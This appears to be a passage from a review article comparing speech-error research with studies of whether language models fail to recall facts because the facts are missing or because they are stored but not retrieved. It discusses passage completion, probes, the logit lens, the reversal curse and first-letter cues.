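Recent studies have returned to spontaneous speech, using transcribed recordings instead of notebooks. In *SPACER*, Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) searched the Switchboard corpus of conversations and found 576 utterances in which a speaker replaced a single word. One speaker, for example, talked of retirees who "don't want the heat of the northeast" and changed "heat" to "cold". The researchers added 480 utterances in which the speaker made no repair. They then showed the uncorrected versions to 66 native English speakers, who could replace a word that seemed wrong.

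Readers made a correction in 45% of their responses to utterances that the speaker had repaired, and in 22% of their responses to utterances that the speaker had not. Speakers were more likely to repair a word that differed more from its replacement in meaning and sound. Readers tended to correct words that fitted badly with what came before or that sounded like a more plausible alternative. Speakers can compare a word with what they meant to say, but readers have to guess the intended meaning from the context.

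The method misses slips that speakers never repaired and includes some changes that are hardly slips. One speaker changed "east coast" to "northeast coast", which makes the phrase more precise but does not suggest that the speaker had mistakenly selected a competing word. Readers also agreed only modestly, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, asked which wrong word a speaker is likely to say. They separated the influence of the words already spoken from that of the words still to come. For the second they used a measure called conditional pointwise mutual information:

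log p(word | past and future) − log p(word | past)

The measure is positive when the later words make a word more likely than the earlier words alone did. For example, many verbs can follow "it's not against the law to", but "alligators through the mail" makes "send" much more likely. In natural substitution errors, a word was more likely to replace the intended one if the earlier words made it predictable, and less likely to do so if the later words made it predictable. This measure was the strongest contextual predictor of which word replaced the intended one.

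The wrong word thus typically fits what the speaker has already said better than it fits the rest of what they planned to say. Upadhye and Futrell can observe that plan only through the words the speaker went on to say, which may have changed after the error. Even so, the result links wrong word choices both to how easily a word follows from what the speaker has just said and to the separate constraint of what the speaker still means to say.

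## Is the fact missing from the model, or stored but not retrieved?

If a model answers a question wrongly but produces or recognizes the right answer under other conditions, researchers infer that it had probably stored the fact, much as they do with people who have aphasia. They have tested for this in three ways: letting the model continue the text from which it probably learned the fact, comparing the scores it gives to right and wrong answers, and searching its internal states for the right answer. These tests help the model in different ways, so they may disagree about the same error.

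### Completing the source passage

For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is very probably in models' training data. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

To test whether a model had stored the fact that Paterson is the band's bassist, the researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to Paterson's name, and had it continue the text. A model trained for conversation may continue in some other plausible way, so another task gave the same passage and then asked for the bassist's name. To test what they call knowledge, the researchers asked four short questions without the passage. Two direct questions follow the article's order, naming the band and asking for the bassist, and two reversed questions name the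 bassist and ask for the band. In each direction, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other sounds conversational.

Thirteen models answered each question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. (A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.) The grade for a question *q* is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where *c* and *i* are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, leaving out answers too vague to judge. Two definitions follow:

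- A model has stored a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tasks.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four short questions.

The definitions of storage and knowledge differ because they need different evidence. A model is unlikely to reproduce a specific, hard-to-guess fact by accident, so a single success suggests that the fact is stored in its parameters. Knowledge, in this sense, means dependable access. A model that can name a band's bassist but cannot name the band when given the bassist has stored the fact in some form, but a user cannot rely on retrieving it.

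The models answered the short questions both with and without thinking (writing intermediate text before the answer). The passage tasks never allowed thinking, because a model might then work out the answer from other facts. Combining the results gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
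|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Stored, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Stored, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Stored, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Not stored, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By this test, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had stored 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro did not know 26% of all the facts even though it had stored them, and for GPT-5 this share was 34%. Thinking reduced these shares to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2 had stored somewhat fewer facts, but it had still stored about 72% of those it did not know with thinking. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of missing facts from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not known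 even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

The two definitions would produce a gap even if all the questions were equally hard. Suppose a model passes any given question with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It then passes at least one of two passage tasks 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²), but all four short questions only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Real results are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but part of the difference between 95% and 62% for GPT-5 comes from the stricter requirement to pass all four short questions.

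Results for each direction give a fairer comparison. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, and both reversed questions for 74%. So it could not reliably recall about one stored fact in six, even when the question followed the order of the article. For 40% to 50% of the facts that the larger models did not know, they failed only on reversed questions. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a fact that a model can state in one order counts as stored in the other.

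Calderon and colleagues call all stored but unknown facts recall failures. This category is broader than retrieval failure because they observe only the model's written answer. It also includes cases in which the model retrieved the right answer internally but then gave a different one.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, but not much less likely to be stored. The researchers compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the stored facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. The gap in recall was larger than the gap in storage for ten of the thirteen models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not stored many of the rare facts.

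Wording mattered less, and none of 104 statistical comparisons showed a significant difference between article-like and conversational questions. These comparisons measured the models' overall success, so they don't show whether rewording helps a model recall some facts but stops it from recalling others.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, the gain was 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. Among models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, but less than 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. The storage test therefore predicts which facts a model can recover. This is some evidence that the test measures more than success at completing text.

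The newest models in the study date from late 2025. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts for which sources give more than one account. The three strongest models failed to recall any verified answer on only 2.19% to 2.65% of the questions. This is far below the 11% to 12% in the table, but the test was much easier because the models normally used reasoning and needed only one of several documented answers to avoid a complete failure. Larger models more often gave every documented answer, but they also more often gave only some of them, and the share of partial answers rose from 17% to 59%. These results suggest that strong models can usually recall at least one documented answer, but they do not show whether the omitted answers were missing from the model or stored but not retrieved.

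### Could the passage help the model guess?

The storage test gives the model at least 30 words of the article. Those words may help the model retrieve a stored fact, but they may also narrow the possibilities enough for a good guess. A model that had learned only that Bobby Paterson played bass in Glasgow in the 1980s might name him when given text about a Glasgow band formed in 1985, even if it had not stored who formed Love and Money.

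Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject answers that were easy to guess. For example, they instructed it to reject "South Africa" as the end of a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg. This filter relies on Gemini's judgement of which answers are guessable, not on how often models guess them correctly.

Gemma 3 1B received the same passages and passed the storage test on only 14% of the facts, so the passages alone do not give away most of the answers. But a stronger model has more related facts to guess from, so GPT-5 may be able to guess more of them. Guessing could also affect the results for thinking, because the facts a model can guess from a passage may also be the ones it can work out when it thinks. Passages about events after a model's training ended would be a direct control, because the model could complete them correctly only by guessing or inference.

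Research on memorization shows that a model can sometimes complete a text it was not trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that models completed word for word although a filter had removed them from the training data. One is a calendar of consecutive dates, which a model can continue by following the pattern. Another is a numbered list of American presidents and their terms, which a model can continue from facts it learned elsewhere. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the effect after removing 1,000 memorized sequences from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters.

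Completing the calendar is not evidence that the model stored a fact, but completing the list of presidents is, even if the model never saw that particular list. Paterson's name does not follow from any pattern in the passage, so for facts like this one the more serious risk is that the model guesses from related facts. Such guesses probably make the 95% to 98% figure too high, by an unknown amount. The error would have to be very large to reverse the main finding for the strongest models, which is that stored but unknown facts outnumber missing ones. The ratio is at least three to one in GPT-5 and more than six to one in Gemini 3 Pro.

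### Ranking an answer that the model never writes

A model may also favour the right answer when shown it, yet never generate it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, sampled 1,000 more, and had another model mark each as correct or incorrect. If the samples did not include the dataset's answer, which happened for 64% of the questions, they added it to the candidates.

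They then measured how well a model separates right candidates from wrong ones:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and Gekhman and colleagues say the model knows the fact perfectly. Their full definition averages K over all phrasings of a question, but their experiment used only one.

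K depends on where the scores come from. Three of the scores used only the model's output probabilities. One was the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × …

One score based on the model's output was the probability of the answer, adjusted for its length. Another was the probability that the model would write "True" if asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers also trained a linear probe to predict correctness from the model's internal state after it had read the question and a candidate answer. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the average K is significantly higher for the probe's score than for every score based on the output.

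One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. There were two correct candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which made eight correct-incorrect pairs. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Scoring answers by the probability of generating them ranked the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, so K was 3/8. Scoring them by the probability of "True" gave a K of 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so its K was 1.

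The probe did better than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the added right answer above every wrong candidate. The 9% falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.01.

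This result suggests failed retrieval more than failed selection. The probe reads a state that the model computed after processing the answer. A high score can show that the model connects the question and the answer when it has both, but not that it retrieved the answer from the question alone. If the right answer had been nearly as likely as the model's wrong answers, some of the 1,000 samples should have contained it.

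### What else could the probe be detecting?

A probe can predict whether a model's answer is correct without detecting a stored fact. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes information that any model could extract from the question, such as its topic, from information about the tested model's own memory. Researchers can separate the two by trying to predict one model's errors from the states of a different model given the same question. Gekhman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question, since the question's topic cannot favour one answer over another.

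The wording of the answers may still give clues to which are correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that in the common set-up where models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes of internal states. In Gekhman and colleagues' most striking cases, the right answer comes from a dataset and the wrong ones from the model, so a difference in how they are written could help the probe. In the Volvo example, preferring answers that repeat a word from the question would also give a K of 1.

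Villuri and colleagues also found that information that seems hidden inside a model may already be in its output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid, and it answered "YES" every time. A probe trained on its internal states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time. The difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" ranked them correctly 89% of the time, without any training. But the model's bias toward "YES" was so strong that variation in this difference never changed its answer. Correcting for the bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

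A constant preference of this kind cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. The experiment tested logic rather than memory for facts, but it does show that the choice of output score matters. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" both had a 0.980 probability of "True". This tie counts against the model, but comparing logits might have separated the two answers.

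When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only modestly, from 21.2% for greedy decoding to 23.7%, although the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions. Adding the dataset's answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%. Together, the results make it likely that these models store some facts they almost never produce. The number of such facts is less certain, because the experiment does not fully separate memory for a fact from clues in the answer's text.

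### Looking for the answer inside the model

Yu and colleagues looked for the right answer at the step in the three-step account of recall where a model builds up information about the subject. They used about 80,000 fill-in prompts with a single correct answer and three older models (Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B). When a model gave a wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP at the last token of the subject and recorded the best rank that the first token of the right answer reached in any layer.

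If the right answer reached the top 1% of the vocabulary, they classified the error as an extraction error. In these cases, the model had found the answer among the subject's attributes, but attention in the upper layers had failed to select it. If the answer never reached the top 1%, they classified the error as an enrichment error. The top 1% was 320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for the other two models. The answer passed this threshold for the vast majority of prompts that the models completed correctly.

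| Model | Correct answers | Enrichment, share of errors | Extraction, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Pythia and GPT-J had almost the same accuracy but nearly opposite kinds of error.

These categories do not correspond exactly to missing and stored facts, because a token can reach the top 320 even if the model has not stored the fact. For example, a country's name may raise the scores of dozens of its cities, including the capital, whether or not the model has stored which city is the capital. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often wrong answers of the same type also reach the top 1%.

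An answer ranked outside the top 1% may also be stored in the model. In Geva and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, the right answer's average rank in the subject's state was outside the top 1%, yet the model still produced it. Yu and colleagues' measure was more generous because they took the best rank across layers, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on where and how the rank is measured. An enrichment error may therefore mean that the model lacks the fact, or that the subject's name failed to activate it.

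To check that the two kinds of error have different causes, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's token vectors and kept the runs in which the noise moved the model towards the right answer. They then swapped the outputs of single components between the noisy and original runs, and measured how the balance between the right and wrong answers changed. Lower-layer MLPs at the subject had the most influence for enrichment errors, and upper attention layers just before the answer had the most for extraction errors.

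This is good evidence that the errors arise in different places, but weaker evidence about what the model had stored. The noise may have reduced how much the subject raised the wrong answer's probability, without helping the model retrieve the right answer. The rule for keeping a run was also loose. As printed, it requires the natural log of the wrong answer's probability divided by the right answer's to be below 1, so the wrong answer could still be up to 2.7 times as likely as the right one.

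In extraction errors, the subject's token vector was also more strongly associated with both the right answer (1.17, against 0.47 in enrichment errors) and the wrong one (1.69 against 0.81). Extraction errors were easier to reverse. Noise failed to make the model prefer the right answer in 45% of attempts for extraction errors and in 86% for enrichment errors. Average entropy, which rises with uncertainty, was lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76). This contradicts Yu and colleagues' statement that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, so these results do not support using uncertainty to recognize such errors.

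They also tried to repair the errors by training the models to give the right answer more weight in the MLPs' outputs and the wrong answer less weight in the attention outputs. They tested the repaired models on rephrased versions of Natural Questions benchmark questions that the models had originally got wrong. The repaired models answered 44% to 48% of these correctly, compared with 34% to 42% after ordinary fine-tuning, and kept 89% to 96% of the answers that had been right before. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, the advantage was smaller, and for Pythia a method that changes only the decoding did slightly better.

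The training supplied the right answers, so a model could have improved by learning new facts as well as by retrieving ones it had already stored. The training also adjusted both components at once. The repair therefore does not show which facts the models had stored, or whether each kind of error needs its own fix.

### The reversal curse

A model trained on a fact in one order often cannot answer a question that requires the opposite order. Berglund and colleagues documented this effect in 2024 and named it the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it as failing to predict A from B using the inverse relation, after training on the relation from A to B. Swapping the names does not always produce a valid inverse, because "Canberra is a city" does not imply that "a city is Canberra". A fair test uses a proper inverse,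 such as asking who directed a film after training on "[person] is the director of [film]".

The reversal curse is a useful test case because it can look like either a retrieval failure or a missing fact. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models they tested had stored the connection in both directions but could not always recall it. When the models had to write the answer, twelve of the thirteen did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. When they could choose from four options, nine did better on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well in both directions.

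Answering a multiple-choice question correctly does not show that a model has stored the fact in the direction asked. If a question asks which band Paterson played bass in and offers Love and Money as an option, the model can check that option using the forward fact, from the band to its bassist, without a stored path from Paterson to the band. A model may also choose correctly without having stored the fact in either direction. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of word retrieval, warns that a definition can be clear enough for a model to pick the right word from four options without having stored it.

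Training experiments suggest that models may store the two directions of a fact separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, many in both orders so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible. They presented some facts only in the forward order, then asked about them in reverse. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on these reversed questions was close to zero.

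Training models to fill in hidden parts of the text worked better on reversed questions. On facts about invented celebrities, accuracy was 86.4% for BERT-Large, which reads text in both directions, and 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right. But when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, and so never made the models predict it, accuracy fell to zero on all three sets of facts tested.

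The models' internal states showed no sign that a fact and its reverse were stored as a single record. The states for the two remained far apart, and in Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a nonlinear link could still exist. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its simplified model, forward and reversed facts depend on different blocks of a weight matrix. Training only on forward facts leaves the block for reversed facts at zero, so the reversed facts are missing from the parameters.

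The evidence from training is stronger for facts that a model sees in only one order, but real facts seldom appear that way. Texts about Love and Money may mention Paterson before or after the band, which could explain why GPT-5 answers 74% of reversed questions about stored facts instead of almost none. It may fail on the rest because those facts rarely appeared in the reversed order in its training data, or because it has stored them in that order but does not retrieve them. Thinking cut the gap between GPT-5's forward and reversed scores from nine points to two, but this fits both explanations, because a model that thinks can list possible bands and check each one in the forward direction.

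Calderon and colleagues' storage test cannot show whether the reversed fact is missing or stored but not retrieved, because both passage tasks require the model to name the bassist. Passing them shows that the model has stored the forward fact, and under the paper's definitions any failure on a reversed question then counts as a failure of recall. A test for the reversed fact would use a passage that mentions Paterson first and stops before the name of the band. If a model could complete that passage but not answer the reversed question, that would be much better evidence of a retrieval failure.

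### When the tests disagree

Different tests have given conflicting results for the same facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) tested a model before and after fine-tuning on example answers. The share of TriviaQA questions on which the model's answer exactly matched the right one fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. When the researchers supplied the correct text and read off the model's scores, the first token of the right answer also ranked first almost as often as before. The fine-tuned model had apparently kept most of the facts but become worse at producing them in open-ended answers. Some of the fall in exact matches could also reflect a change in format, since a correct answer that is worded differently doesn't count as a match.

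The three main tests could similarly disagree about Love and Money. Suppose a model completes the Wikipedia passage with "Bobby Paterson" but names the guitarist, James Grant, when asked the short question. By Calderon and colleagues' definition, it has stored the fact but does not know it. A probe might still rank Grant above Paterson, and so provide no evidence that the fact was stored, because the scoring test includes the question and candidate answers but not the passage. The logit lens might also not find "Bobby" among the top 1% of tokens at the band's name, which would make the failure an enrichment error. All three results would be consistent if the model could reach the fact only by using details in the passage, or if it had guessed the name from them.

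A model might also show the opposite pattern, continuing the passage with a wrong name while a probe ranks Paterson first and the logit lens finds "Bobby" in the top 1%. This could mean that the model had stored the fact in a form that the passage did not bring out. But "Bobby" is a common first name among musicians, and the probe might have responded to some feature of the written answer.

A positive result is therefore only as reliable as the controls against guessing and misleading clues, and a negative result shows only that one method did not find the fact. Calderon, Gekhman and Yu, each working with colleagues, used different models and questions, so we cannot tell from their percentages how often the three tests would disagree. To find out, researchers would have to apply all three to the same errors in one open model.

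## Does a hint about the start of an answer bring it out?

A person with a word on the tip of the tongue can often say it after hearing its first sound. Researchers have tried something similar with language models. When a model answers wrongly, they give it a cue, such as the first letter or token of the right answer, and check whether it produces the rest. If it does, the model had probably stored the answer in some form. But a cue also narrows the possibilities, so the model may have guessed an answer that fits.

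### Why use a cue instead of multiple choice?

A model can pass a multiple-choice test without having stored the answer, by rejecting the options that fit the question badly. To measure this effect for *Knowing Without Naming*, Yuhan Xia and colleagues gave models a definition and four words to choose from, but replaced the right word with a decoy, a wrong word that fitted the definition fairly well. Models consistently chose the decoy in 28% to 41% of cases. With the right word restored, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. This margin doesn't measure memory alone, because the right word fits the definition better than the decoy.

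Using rarer words made the test easier. Xia and colleagues added 500 rare English words, such as "dittany", "tenesmus" and "muntjac". When four models failed to produce a word, they recognized the right option in 635 cases and clearly failed to recognize it in only 18. The wrong options came from such distant subjects that the models could rule them out without knowing the right word.

A model told that a word begins with "u" still has to produce the rest of the word, because a cue offers no options to compare.

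### First letters and dictionary definitions

The main experiment used 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions, each of a single word. Qwen2.5-72B reworded the dictionary definitions so that models could not simply complete a familiar entry. The six main models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters.

A model failed on a definition if it missed the word in all 21 attempts, one with greedy decoding and 20 with sampling. A model that produces a word in 10% of samples would still miss it in all 20 about 12% of the time, so a model that failed may still be able to produce the word, but only rarely. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English definitions and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, which were harder by design.

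For example, when given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 new samples. It never gave that answer when it tried again without the letter or with a wrong letter.

Some words would turn up with more attempts alone, so Xia and colleagues compared the cue with a plain retry of 20 new samples. The cue was the first letter in English and the first character in Chinese. The table shows the share of failures in which at least one new sample contained the right word. (The figures for wrong cues count one extra attempt.)

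| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Models therefore recovered a larger share of the words with the correct cue than with a retry, by about 50 percentage points in English and about 30 in Chinese. Every model gained in both languages, by 14 to 55 points.

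Some of the definitions fit more than one word, so a cue might only show the model which acceptable answer the researchers wanted. Three annotators checked 640 English definitions and judged by majority vote that 330 fit only one word. The gain was 50.5 points on these and 50.1 on the other 310, so ambiguous definitions do not explain it.

The cue also helped the models produce many words they had failed to recognize. In English, the cue recovered 63% of the words a model had recognized in the multiple-choice test and 49% of those the model had not. A model's failure to recognize a word is therefore poor evidence that it has not stored the word.

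The Chinese results are weaker. Among the words that the models could not produce, those they recognized in the ordinary multiple-choice test outnumbered those they did not by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. Xia and colleagues then used more confusing options and also required four of the models to define the word correctly. The ratios fell to 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese. The strictest count treated a word as unrecognized if the model failed either test or gave an ambiguous result, and the ratios were then 1.7 to 1 in English and 0.65 to 1 in Chinese.

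The filter accounts for part of the fall. Llama-3.1 8B gave acceptable definitions for only 78% of the Chinese words that it could name, so the filter rejects some words the model knows. These ratios do not affect the gain from the cue, which compares the same words with and without the cue. A Chinese character usually reveals more of a word than an English letter does, yet it recovered fewer words, so many of the Chinese words may be missing from the models.

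Asking the models whether they knew a word did not help to identify which words they had stored. They could reply with the word, with "TOT" if they felt they knew it but could not retrieve it, or with "DK" if they did not know it. After a failed attempt, a "TOT" reply was about equally likely whether or not the model could recognize the word. The odds ratio was 1.06, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.50. The number of "TOT" replies depended mainly on the model's family. In a wider comparison of 14 models on the English definitions, it ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B.

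### First tokens and factual questions

Finding the word for a definition is different from recalling a fact about the world. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested cues on factual questions, using 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They placed the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue with greedy decoding. Their main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

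The table shows results for six of the models on about 12,000 English questions from three benchmarks.

| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors corrected by the cue | Right answers spoiled by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 94% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32% | 44.5% | 4.8% |
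| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 46.7% | 4.2% |

The cue corrected 40% to 50% of errors in 13 of the 16 models. In the three weakest models, it corrected 22% to 33%. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them at all but the smallest sizes.

Longer cues helped less than might be expected. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer openings combined. In the largest model of each family, 15% to 19% of errors stayed wrong even when the researchers supplied the full answer. These failures don't always reflect a problem with memory, because a model may continue past the right answer, as when Llama 3.1 8B turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River".

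Sok and colleagues also tested seven languages, and the cue raised every model's accuracy in all seven. The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B, along with the share of first tokens that are a single character.

| Language | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | One-character first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.4% | 72.6% | 20% |
| Spanish | 47.7% | 69.9% | 22% |
| Russian | 43.5% | 52.4% | 56% |
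| Japanese | 38.5% | 57.6% | 50% |
| Chinese | 38.0% | 50.7% | 64% |
| Korean | 32.2% | 50.3% | 65% |
| Arabic | 28.4% | 43.6% | 38% |

Russian had the smallest gain, although the model was more accurate in Russian than in the other four languages with non-Latin scripts. The size of the gain probably depends partly on how much the cue reveals. A Russian cue is often one letter, which leaves many possible answers, while a single Chinese or Korean character specifies much more.

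### Why did a cue recover so few capitals and products?

Xia and colleagues also ran their test on 300 English facts that do not involve matching a word to a definition: 120 capital cities, 90 chemical elements and 90 products of two-digit numbers. The correct cue recovered only 6 of the 303 answers (2.0%) that four models recognized but could not produce, and a wrong cue recovered 4. This seems to conflict with the results for factual questions, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

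| | Words from definitions | Capitals, elements and products | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Xia and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Sok and colleagues |
| What counts as a failure | 21 missed attempts | 21 missed attempts | One wrong greedy answer |
| Cue | First letter, stated in the prompt | First character, stated in the prompt | First token, placed in the answer |
| What counts as a recovery | Right in any of 21 new attempts | Right in any of 21 new attempts | Right in one greedy answer |
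| Recovered | 63% of recognized words | 2% of recognized answers | 40% to 50% of errors in most models |

The size of the cue explains little of the difference. In English, the first tokens averaged three to four characters, so they revealed more than a single letter. But Sok and colleagues also tried a one-character cue with Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,055 questions where the model's own answer began with the wrong character. Allowing only first tokens that began with the right character raised the share of exact matches from 12.1% to 35.6%, compared with 44.7% when the model was given the full first token.

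How the model receives the letter matters more. When the researchers inserted it as a separate token, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points across the three benchmarks, because this splits the answer into tokens the model doesn't normally use for it. For example, the answer "George Carlin" became "Gore Vidal". Stating the letter in the prompt doesn't split the answer this way, so the split doesn't explain the 2% either.

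The choice of facts is a better explanation. Knowing that 47 × 89 begins with 4 does not give the remaining digits of 4,183, which the model has to calculate. Xia and colleagues similarly argue that a model can compute a product from the question but has to remember the form of a word. This argument does not cover capitals and elements, but these may have contributed few of the failures. Each of the four models failed on 96 to 101 of the 300 facts, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Gaps in memory usually shrink as models grow, so the products, or something about the format of the test, probably caused most of the failures. If so, the 2% is weak evidence about a model's ability to recall who founded a band.

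The definition of failure also affects the results. A model that gives one wrong greedy answer might give the right one on its next try, and a cue should correct such errors easily. Across the 16 models, the cue corrected 66% of errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but 30% when it had ranked below 1,000th. The low-ranked cases are more like a word that a model misses 21 times. Counting only such failures would therefore lower the results for factual questions, but probably not to anywhere near 2%.

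### Retrieval or a search constrained by the hint?

A cue could help the model retrieve a stored answer that the question alone prompts too weakly. Alternatively, the model could run a constrained search, looking through its stored words for one that begins correctly and fits the question. In an example from Sok and colleagues, a model is given the hint that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P". It could produce "Paris" without having stored the fact that Paris hosted the Games.

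A model could score well by guessing if one correct answer in 20 samples counts as a success. Suppose eight words with the right first letter fit a definition equally well, and a model samples evenly among them. The right word would appear in at least one of 20 samples 93% of the time (1 − (7/8)²⁰).

Crosswords show how much letters can help a model when they are given as explicit constraints on the answer. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on clues from the *New York Times*. It solved 41% when given only the length of the answer, 60% with a quarter of the letters and 76% with half of them. On cryptic clues, whose answers must be worked out from wordplay, it solved 19%, 34% and 53%. These gains do not show that the model had stored the answer to each clue. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, gained almost nothing from the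 letters on the *Times* clues, so a model may also fail to use a hint about a word it has stored.

Hints can also reveal which wording the researchers expect. *CulturalCrosswords* (Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on riddles about local cultures. Supplying the length of each answer raised agreement with the expected answer by 22.8 points, but by only 8.4 when the researchers also accepted known alternatives. For instance, GPT-5.5 changed "Coca-Cola" to "Coke" when given the length. Adding about a quarter of the letters gave a further 9.6 points, or 8.4 with alternatives accepted. Letters therefore still help the newest models find answers, although here the lengths had already settled much of the wording.

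Several controls cannot distinguish retrieval from constrained search. Xia and colleagues used invented words as targets and gave their first letters or characters as cues. Models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English trials and one of 1,596 Chinese trials. This shows that models rarely build new words to fit a cue, but a search among stored words would also fail to produce invented ones. Similarly, a wrong first letter would interfere with both retrieval and constrained search.

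Sok and colleagues found that a random first token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong token lowered it by about 7 to 15 points. In one of those models, a neutral opening phrase changed accuracy by less than one point. To help, the cue has to match the answer, as both explanations predict.

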